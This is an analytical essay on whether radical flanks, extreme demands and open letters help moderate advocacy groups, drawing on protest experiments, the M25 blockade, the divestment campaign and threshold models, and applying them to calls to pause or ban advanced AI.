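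The American experiment found almost the opposite. In it, 455 people read about two groups campaigning to ban fracking in Uintah County. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant, while support for the radicals fell from 2.70 to 1.91 when the group beside them was peaceful rather than violent. The moderates did gain significantly among readers who already cared about the environment. However, the test of whether those readers reacted differently from the rest was inconclusive, so this is weak evidence that radical flanks increase sympathisers' support for moderates.

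Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because a shared past makes it harder for moderates to look separate from radicals. The American article mentioned that the two groups had once been a single organisation and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. The country and the cause also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

A replication adds to the doubt. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, gave the PlanetVeg story to 127 Americans and found almost no effect on support for the moderates (0.03 of a standard deviation). With so few people, the true effect could still be a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, but a gain as large as the British one is unlikely, at least for American readers.

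What moderates say about radicals may matter more than the radicals' presence. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderate group actively distanced itself from the radicals' actions, not when it endorsed them. Readers saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and identified with it more, which would make sense if contrast depends on seeing two groups instead of one. The experiment compared distancing with endorsement, so it doesn't show what happens to moderates who keep quiet. In Britain, PlanetVeg gained support even though it made no comment on SuperGreens.

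This complicates the idea that a radical flank does the moderates a favour. If moderates benefit only by publicly condemning the radicals, the radicals must accept condemnation from their own side, and a moderate who agrees with the radicals can benefit only by being dishonest.

### The week Just Stop Oil blocked the M25

In experiments, people read about invented groups or a protest they are told to imagine. The best evidence from a real protest comes from Britain. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the blockade. YouGov reached 1,415 of them again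 afterwards.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more conventional environmental group than Just Stop Oil, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. More tellingly, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to show larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth and in identification with it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported these results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, published in *Nature Sustainability*.

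The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth may not be causal, because nobody was randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. The UN climate conference COP27 took place over almost the same fortnight. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change generally, and the wider climate coverage might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have been linked to support for climate policies, and it wasn't. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, since news about a climate summit could make an environmental charity more familiar without changing anyone's mind about policy. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

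The link was also weak, since by the reported test statistics, growth in awareness explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's change in support for Friends of the Earth. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say that surveys around real events have supported the radical-flank effect only "to a very small extent".

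The lack of a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies matters more than the weak link with Friends of the Earth. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to activists, argues that critics worry too much about whether the public likes a tactic and should look at support for policies and willingness to join the movement. By that standard, the M25 blockade achieved little, at least in the short run. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less favourable to climate policies, though this could easily be chance. There were also weak signs that sceptics became more sceptical and supporters more supportive.

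Over three years, Just Stop Oil attracted far more press coverage than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace. Berglund and colleagues found that a news database classed most of this coverage as civil unrest or crime, and that nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group from March 2023 onwards contained the word "eco-zealots". Even so, they found no sign that the campaign turned the public against climate policy, and credited it with forcing politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. They thought its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

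### Why violence changes the answer

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flanks in *Rebels With a Cause* (2025). According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radicals usually either strengthen or weaken the moderates in their movement. Many of the studies found that moderate demands looked more reasonable beside radical ones. When the radicals used violence, though, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", and the backlash often reached the moderates too. Moderates could benefit even if the public did not like the radicals, as long as people could understand the radicals' concerns and did not think they had crossed a moral line.

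The first of those conclusions deserves some suspicion, because researchers and journals prefer to publish findings of an effect. The French experiment, the German one and Kane's replication all found that the moderates' standing hardly changed, and only the German one has so far appeared in a journal. More evidence supports the point about violence, including the studies of armed flanks. Yet the largest gain described above, PlanetVeg's, came from a flank that injured a guard. Violence increases guilt by association, but it also sharpens the contrast between radicals and moderates, so a moderate group with no shared history with the attackers may sometimes benefit overall.

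Moral lines can also differ between countries. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German media coverage of climate protest, told the Hamburg researchers that blocking cars may be the same kind of transgression in Germany as violence is elsewhere.

### Protest and violence against AI companies

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that gunfire hit the house within three days and that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described an attack on a laboratory in which attackers left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. Most of the protest has been peaceful. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026)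 reports that researchers and local people demonstrated at the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people came, and police arrested four for blocking the entrance, according to *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

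Within days of the firebombing, critics blamed the wider movement by association. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Commentators called the suspect an activist of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the violence and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told Fortune (2026) that none contained an explicit call to violence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack.

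Krishnan's remark shows that an official was ready to blame the whole movement, but he may already have had a low opinion of "doomers". It is not evidence that the public blamed the movement too. No known study measures how any of these events affected support for moderate AI safety groups, though one may exist.

Research on other movements suggests that blockading an office probably reduces sympathy for the participants somewhat but has little effect on other groups, while attacking someone's home is much more likely to harm those groups. If the Austrian result applies to acts that serious, the quick condemnations were sensible.

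The positive effect may not carry over to the AI safety movement, which is much smaller and less familiar than the climate movement. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. Most British adults had an opinion of Friends of the Earth before the M25 blockade, but people who have never heard of the Future of Life Institute can't compare it favourably with a more radical group.

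It is also unclear which AI groups are the moderates. PauseAI could count as moderate for its peaceful methods or radical for its demand for a halt. After the attack, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced both organisations as "anti-AI groups facing questions". Readers may put PauseAI in the same category as an arsonist if they sort groups by their demands, but sorting by methods would put it with the people who write open letters.

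Researchers could find out more cheaply by interviewing the same people before and after a planned demonstration, as Social Change Lab did, if the organisers told them the date in advance. To study violence, they would have to use invented news stories, with moderates condemning the attack in one version and staying silent in another. In either case, they should ask about support for AI regulation as well as for the groups, because in Britain the two did not change together.

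## Does an extreme demand, made politely, have the same effect?

The people who signed the pause letter made a radical request, but they blocked no roads and threatened nobody. Most flank studies, including both experiments by Dasch and colleagues, are about radical methods. If onlookers compare groups mainly by how they behave, the gains and losses for moderates that some of these studies found are not evidence for or against open letters. If onlookers also compare what the groups ask for, a call for a halt could make licensing look moderate even without disruptive protest.

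### Separating demands from methods

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of demands and tactics separately in online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Participants read about one group, then about a second, moderate group in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics, making four versions, but described the moderate group identically to everyone.

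The animal-rights experiment had 1,116 participants. The first group's demand was either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or an end to human consumption of animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. The moderate group held demonstrations, with singing and speeches, to raise awareness of cruelty to farm animals.

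The climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, more closely resembles a warning about technology. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, a demand no government would accept. Its activists either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

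In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73.2 out of 100 when the first group used radical methods and 69.3 when it used peaceful ones. In the animal-rights experiment, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 out of 7. Simpson and colleagues attribute both gains to contrast. People who had read about a violent group saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

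Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the climate experiment the P-value was 0.71, which means that if demands made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 71 times in 100. In the animal-rights experiment, people identified somewhat more with the moderates after reading about a group with a radical demand (P = 0.011), which was one weak sign of an effect. The climate experiment did not reproduce this, although it was larger and had better measures. It also kept the same name for the group whose demand varied, whereas the animal-rights experiment called that group "Americans Against Animal Cruelty" when its demand was moderate and "No Animals for Food" when it was radical.

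Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public gives more weight to what a group does, such as throwing stones, than to what it says in a mission statement, which may be careful self-presentation. If so, people who write open letters are at a disadvantage, because they rely on words alone.

A simpler explanation is that the radical methods were more shocking than the radical demands. In the climate experiment, the violent version raised people's ratings of how radical the first group's methods were from 26 to 72. The one-year deadline raised ratings of how radical the group's agenda was from only 40 to 66. A more startling demand might have produced more contrast.

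People did notice the demands, though, because they turned against the group that made them. In the animal-rights experiment, a radical demand lowered support for the first group by 1.9 points on the seven-point scale, about twice as much as radical methods did. A group that asks for too much can therefore make itself unpopular without helping its moderate allies much.

### The comparison that fits an open letter

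The overall test of demands averages across peaceful and violent groups, but an open letter resembles only the version in which a peaceful group makes a radical demand. The separate averages for each version show what happened to the moderates when a peaceful group did this.

| What people read about the first group | Support for animal-rights moderates (out of 7) | Support for climate moderates (out of 100) |
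|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful methods | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful methods | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical methods | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical methods | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group was peaceful, a radical demand was associated with slightly higher support for the moderates in both experiments. Both gains are small enough to be chance, but a useful effect is also possible. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, puts the true effect in the climate experiment between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of more than 5. The top of that range is higher than the gain of less than 4 points from radical methods, which Simpson and colleagues count as effective.

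In the animal-rights experiment, the radical demand seemed to help the moderates when the group making it was peaceful and to hurt them a little when it was violent, so the two effects nearly cancelled out on average. The difference between these effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.064). The climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This evidence is too weak to build much on, but it leaves open the possibility that a radical demand helps moderates slightly when it is made politely but not when it is accompanied by violence.

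The moderate group would probably benefit less outside a survey. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, and Simpson and colleagues caution that this makes contrast more likely. After a longer gap, people might remember only that climate activists are extreme, and apply that impression to the next group they hear about. Similarly, a voter who reads about a demand to halt AI in March might assume that the supporters of a licensing bill in November are extreme too.

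Every participant also read about a second group, so the experiments compare the effect of a radical second group with that of a moderate one. People deciding whether to issue a warning usually choose instead between making a radical demand and keeping quiet. The experiments would not detect effects that any second group would have, such as making the first group look more normal or the whole movement look more tiresome.

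### Extreme options on a list of policies

Support for a group also differs from support for a law. Defenders of extreme demands usually argue that a proposed ban makes licensing look moderate, whoever proposes it. Six survey experiments published in 2017 come closer to testing that claim. Participants ranked mainstream liberal and conservative policies on several American issues, and some also saw a more extreme proposal from one side.

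Seeing the extreme proposal led people to place the mainstream policy on the same side nearer the political centre, and support for that policy rose. People's own positions on the issues showed no sign of having moved, but they now thought the mainstream policy was closer to what they wanted.

This is the most direct evidence that an extreme demand can help a moderate one without radical methods. The result may differ from that of Simpson and colleagues because a policy on a list has no activists attached for people to dislike. A list also puts the options side by side, which makes comparison almost unavoidable. Legislators sometimes have competing bills in front of them, but voters seldom do.

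Some participants in the last of these studies saw extreme proposals from both sides, which is closer to real politics. Some people want to halt advanced AI, and others want no regulation of it. If a proposed ban makes compulsory audits look moderate, a proposal for no rules could do the same for voluntary promises, and the two effects would work against each other.

Demands that contain a number might work in another way, through *anchoring*, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards a figure they have just seen. In a series of experiments, *Anchoring Political Preferences* found no evidence that arbitrary numbers affected which policies people wanted, but found strong effects from numbers clearly related to the proposal. So a request for a six-month pause might make people more willing to accept a two-month delay before each new release. It is much less likely to affect how strict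 they think an audit should be, because six months is not a measure of strictness.

### The campaign to sell fossil fuel shares

In 2012 the environmental writer Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. His organisation, 350.org, then began a divestment campaign to make universities sell their holdings in the industry. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who studied the campaign's effect on the press, wrote in The Conversation that its objective was "largely impossible to fulfill". After five years, the campaign had shown little effect on the major companies' share prices.

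McKibben might not have called this a failure, since he hoped to weaken the companies politically even more than financially. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that 749 institutions had joined the campaign by September 2017. Unlike the pause letter, the campaign therefore had a steady series of small victories to announce on the way to a goal that was out of reach.

Schifeling and Hoffman used text-analysis software to study about 42,000 articles about climate change, published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They mapped the people and ideas in the coverage as a network and measured how central each one was. According to Roberts, they looked first for a rise in mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then for signs that the idea of divestment was spreading without mention of its originators, and then for changes in the rest of the debate.

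Around the start of 2013, divestment moved from the edge of the network towards its centre, and so did more conventional liberal proposals. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that the centrality scores of traditionally liberal climate issues grew by 97 per cent on average, and that of a carbon tax by 134 per cent. The scores slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015, but these ideas stayed more central than before the campaign.

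The campaign's message also changed as it spread. Business publications such as *The Economist* and Bloomberg began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning reserves of coal, oil and gas that would lose their value if nobody could burn them. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the subject. They could all treat it as a financial risk without having to agree that the industry was wicked.

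Schifeling and Hoffman think this explains why Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a 2014 book that attacked capitalism itself, had a far more limited effect on the debate. A fund manager can turn "sell your oil shares" into a question about risk but can do nothing with a call to "shred capitalism". On this account, a radical demand helps only if people in the mainstream can restate it in terms they already use. A demand to abandon AI forever would do badly by this standard, but a demand to halt AI development until somebody shows that AI is safe would do fairly well, because a regulator can restate it as a safety test that companies must pass before they release a product.

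The comparison with Klein is less informative than it looks. Her book came out little more than a year before the study period ended, and Schifeling and Hoffman say it may be too early to tell. Divestment also had an organisation behind it and students pressing the demand on their universities, whereas Klein's idea appeared in a book. Her idea may have spread less because fewer people were promoting it.

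A larger problem with crediting the campaign for the rest of the shift is that other events may explain it. Severe weather and carbon pollution both moved towards the centre of the coverage. But Hurricane Sandy had flooded parts of New York in October 2012, just before the rise, and in 2014 the Obama administration introduced its Clean Power Plan to limit emissions from power stations. Newspapers would have covered both events without McKibben. The campaign is a much better explanation for the spread of "stranded assets", because a storm would not have led journalists to write about them.

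A high score on the network map also doesn't measure approval. An editorial denouncing a carbon tax connects it to other climate issues just as well as one supporting it, and Congress passed no carbon tax in those years. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* discusses criticism from Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar who argued that McKibben's protests and civil disobedience did not translate into a pragmatic set of policies. Some of the attention McKibben won may have come from these methods rather than from his demands.

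### How the press can move when voters do not

Four survey experiments published in 2023 tested whether news of divestment changes what the public wants. The first three involved 1,629 people in the United States, 711 in India and 575 in South Africa, and the fourth involved another 1,030 Americans. In the first three, participants read a mock Associated Press article about 1,000 organisations considering selling their fossil fuel holdings, but a comparison group in the first American experiment received no information. The researchers varied whether the organisations went ahead, how much money they stood to lose and whether they included unlikely sellers such as businesses and religious bodies. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched a video made by 350.org.

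None of the four showed a statistically significant effect on support for climate policies. When the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds, a few significant effects appeared, but they were tiny, such as 0.07 points on a five-point scale in India. It made no difference whether selling was expensive or who sold. Participants who read that the organisations had sold were more likely to think divestment was becoming common, so they had taken in the news.

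The first American experiment had about 700 people in each group of its main comparison, so a large effect there is unlikely. The Indian and South African experiments could have missed a modest effect. A single article also poorly represents a campaign that people hear about for years from newspapers, friends and their own universities.

These results are compatible with Schifeling and Hoffman's if the campaign changed what journalists, investors and officials talked about but not what most people wanted. Editors and financial analysts follow a debate closely enough to notice a new position. They can also adopt a phrase such as "stranded assets" without joining a movement. Most voters see little of this, and they have usually made up their minds on a subject as familiar and partisan as climate change.

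Officials can be grateful for a radical. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for David Brower, the combative former head of the Sierra Club, because he made it "so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". Train was describing a contrast effect that had benefited him. But he was talking about his own position in an argument among people who all knew who Brower was, and a voter reading a news article is in a very different situation.

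The experiments and the newspaper study also measured different things at different times. The experiments took place in 2021, when the campaign was about nine years old. Any shift in public opinion it had already caused would have affected every participant, including those who read nothing about it that day, so the experiments could only detect the effect of one more piece of news. The article described institutions that had sold or kept their shares. It did not set an extreme demand beside a moderate one, so the experiments tested whether people follow the example of institutions and hardly tested the contrast effect.

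How much a change in elite debate matters probably depends on whom the policy burdens. A carbon tax raises prices for nearly everyone, so legislators have reason to fear voters who dislike it, even if the business press discusses the idea often. Rules for training the most powerful AI systems would directly burden only a handful of companies, so legislators could adopt them without much change in public opinion, although the companies would have strong reason to lobby against them.

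### Asking for more in order to get less

Some people defend large demands as a bargaining method. Psychologists call it the *door-in-the-face technique*, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tried it on 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked some students only to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, unpaid, and 83 per cent declined, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*. They first asked others to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After refusing, these students agreed to the zoo trip much more often.

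Unlike many famous findings in social psychology, this one held up in a careful replication. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues put the same questions to people at the University of Cologne 45 years after the original study. Writing for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Genschow reported that the 410 people they approached responded in almost exactly the same pattern.

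Cialdini attributes the effect to reciprocity. When the asker drops the large request, the other person sees a concession and feels obliged to make one in return. Genschow's further analyses supported this explanation. But it implies that the technique should work only when the same person makes both requests to the same listener, and the listener still remembers refusing the first.

Public warnings rarely meet these conditions. The Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, and the laboratories declined. Lawmakers who later considered audits or licences had not refused any request, so they had no reason to feel they owed a concession. Often the later request came from someone else, months or years afterwards. The institute had also put its regulatory proposals in the same letter as the pause, so it was not retreating to them after a refusal.

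A lobbyist comes closer to the laboratory conditions by asking a senator to sponsor a moratorium and, if the senator refuses, proposing an auditing bill in the same meeting. Even then, a senator who agrees may not follow through. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that a review by Feeley and colleagues found the technique good at getting people to agree to donate but far less successful at getting them to hand over the money. In Cialdini's experiment, the students who agreed after first refusing also turned up in greater numbers, according to EBSCO, an educational publisher, but a promise to spend two hours at a zoo is easier to keep than a promise to vote against one's party.

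The technique may also work less well if the other person notices it, as the Harvard programme warns. A campaigner who tells reporters that nobody expected a yes makes the technique very easy to notice. It also works better for someone who is bluffing than for someone who means what they ask. A person who sincerely believes that only a halt would be safe can accept an auditing bill as progress, but can't honestly present it as enough. A legislator who expects to hear the larger demand again next year has less reason to see the smaller request as a concession.

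### What this means for a demand to halt AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether hearing a demand for a pause or ban on AI makes people more favourable to milder rules. Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is roughly what Simpson and colleagues' averages suggest for a peaceful group with a radical demand.

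Opinion about AI may be easier to shift than opinion about climate change. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most knew little about AI and were pessimistic about its effect on jobs, and that AI was not yet a strongly polarising issue. The divestment researchers had expected news to matter most on subjects like this, where people know little and have not taken sides. If they were right, their results understate what a warning about AI could do. But an extreme demand could also do more damage, because people who are easy to persuade are also easy to put off.

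The University of Zurich reports that when Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi exposed people to apocalyptic warnings about AI, the participants remained just as alert to its present harms, so this feared kind of damage has not shown up so far. But they tested stories about catastrophe, not demands that anybody stop.

Polls suggest that a contrast effect would add little to American voters' support for AI standards. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, standards to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and different wording might have produced smaller majorities. Still, if nearly four in five voters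 already want standards, a call for a ban can't make standards much more popular by comparison.

Voters may not regard a halt as extreme. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody proved it safe. Again, the pollster was a campaigner, and people who support a pause when asked about it alone may well prefer standards when offered a choice. But a demand that most people would accept cannot make another demand look moderate to them. If calls for a halt make licensing look reasonable, the effect is more likely among legislators, officials and company executives, many of whom think a halt extreme, and none of these experiments was designed to study them.

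## Can an ignored warning change what people are willing to say?

Legislators, officials and company executives have reputations to protect, so what they say about AI in public can differ from what they think. Economists call this *preference falsification*, a term coined by Timur Kuran. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models it as a trade-off. A person with private preference *x* chooses the public preference *y* that maximises R(y) + N(y|x). R is the reward for being known to hold *y*, which grows as more people openly support it. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. When few people admit to a worry, silence brings the greater reward. Once enough others speak, someone may voice a worry they have had for years, without having learned anything new about the danger.

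Kuran argues that revolutions take people by surprise because those who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, and so mislead one another about how strong the opposition is. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

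He also warns that such events look inevitable afterwards because they expose discontent that nobody could see before. That warning applies to Tegmark's comment about "pent up anxiety", which also came after the event.

### One voice and ten listeners

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a single person. He defined a person's *threshold* as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits speaking out.

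Imagine ten colleagues who all privately worry about a technology. One will say so after one other person has, the next after two others have, and so on up to someone who waits for ten. Nobody will go first, so all ten stay silent, and each may conclude that the others aren't worried. Then an outsider, who doesn't care whether anyone else has spoken, publishes a warning. The first colleague now speaks up, which makes two speakers, so the second does too, and so on until all ten have spoken.

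Suppose the most willing colleague needs two people to speak first instead of one, so the thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. The outsider publishes the same warning, and nobody follows. The first group ended up with ten new speakers and this one has none, even though the two groups are almost equally worried.

For a large group, Granovetter writes the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r. The process stops when F(r) = r. He concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Silence after a warning therefore doesn't reliably show that nobody agreed with it, and a rush of talk may not mean that many people changed their minds.

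The example also shows why campaigners collect signatures. If two outsiders publish the warning together, both colleagues with a threshold of 2 speak up, and everyone else follows. A long list can overcome much larger gaps between thresholds, but only if readers care what the signatories think. An engineer who is waiting for ten engineers she respects to speak up may ignore thousands of signatures from strangers.

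Real people are less predictable than these colleagues, which affects how much credit a warning deserves. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes acted before reaching their thresholds or failed to act after reaching them. A little of this randomness made the outcome depend much less on any one threshold. Groups with too few people willing to go first could also start by chance, and chance had stronger effects in larger groups.

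Suppose that in the second group of colleagues, after the outsider's warning, each of the two with a threshold of 2 has a 5 per cent chance each month of speaking one step early. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year, leading all the others to speak, is then about 71 per cent. This supports the objection that the pause letter only brought the discussion of AI forward. To give the letter much credit, its defenders have to assume that it could close a gap that stray remarks could not.

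### An experiment in Pittsburgh

Some of the best evidence that public information can make people more willing to express a view comes from research on hostility to immigrants. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They offered participants money to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. Half expected other participants from their area to see their decision, and half expected to stay anonymous. The researchers also truthfully told some participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, and the others that Hillary Clinton had won the county.

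People who had read about Clinton's win were less likely to accept the offer in public than in private, which suggests they feared disapproval. This gap disappeared among people who had read about Trump's win, who donated more often in public than the first group but no more often in private. The news seems to have made people who already disliked immigration more comfortable showing it, without making anyone dislike it more.

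Listeners also reacted to this kind of news. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to a public donor if they had read that Trump won the donor's area. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the Democrats attributed the donation partly to social pressure. So when a view seems popular, speakers may be right to expect less punishment for expressing it.

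An open letter is weaker evidence of what other people think than an election. Elections count secret votes from millions of people, while a letter lists only those who chose to sign it. Even if all the pause letter's nearly 32,000 signatories had been American, they would have made up only about one adult in 8,000. Readers could learn little more from it than that some famous people and AI experts were worried. That may be enough for a journalist or a junior researcher, who cares what those people think, but a senator learns little about voters from it.

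### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Tegmark told Albergotti that after the letter politicians "suddenly feel so comfortable asking questions" about AI, and that people from far outside the field had joined in. If he was right, what people said in public should have changed more than what they privately thought, as it did in Pittsburgh.

Polls only partly support this account. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in December 2022, and 52 per cent in August 2023. The first figure supports Tegmark's premise that many people were already worried. But people answer such surveys privately, so the increase suggests that more of them had become worried, not just that worried people had become more willing to talk. The release of GPT-4 between the two polls can explain the increase at least as well as the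 letter can. The letter may also have persuaded some people, but that is different from making it safe for them to speak.

Newspaper coverage is no better for separating the causes, because each new model's release also prompts stories about AI. It would be more useful to count the prominent people who first voiced fears about AI after the letter, and to ask them whether they had those fears before and, if so, why they had kept quiet.

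The most striking change among prominent people came two months after the letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included the heads of three of the leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter.

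At least two signatories, Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, probably signed the new statement because it asked for less than the pause letter, not because the letter had made the subject more respectable, as a defender of it could argue. The statement was much easier to sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that, unlike the letter, it called for no restrictions. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he hadn't been waiting for others to speak first. Hinton signed the statement although he thought a pause made no sense.

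The shorter statement that followed the pause letter may have done more than the letter to change what other people could say. A civil servant who raised the risk of extinction could now point out that the heads of the companies building AI had raised it too, which made it harder for colleagues to dismiss the idea as the fantasy of people who didn't understand the technology. If so, some of the credit people give the pause letter belongs to the statement.

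Neither statement appears to have turned Americans steadily against AI. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. That is evidence against a large and lasting effect on opinion, but people can like a technology more and still feel freer to criticise it than they did in 2022.

### A duke, a chief scientist and 267 anonymous employees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence asked for much more than a six-month pause. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that such AI would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing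 broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

This breadth could matter more than the number of names. A Republican who worries about AI might have feared sounding like a left-wing academic, and a Democrat might have feared sounding like Bannon. With both sides on one list, neither can easily treat the worry as belonging to the other party. Whether the list had this effect is unknown. One sign of it would be politicians from both parties starting to use the statement's language where it could hurt them politically.

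The leaders of the large AI companies were absent again. They have signed or stayed away according to what a statement asked for:

| Statement | Request | Leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | All three signed |
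| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | None signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI development | Amodei signed; OpenAI endorsed it |

The last statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Like Tegmark, he wanted to create common knowledge, but of a different belief. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals needs to know that they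 would accept a joint arrangement, and their senior scientists' signatures are some evidence of that.

Speaking openly still seems to have been risky. According to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, although several of their most senior colleagues had signed openly. Some may have wanted privacy. By a count that thezvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which may have made signing feel safer there, but the company may also employ more people who worry about AI.

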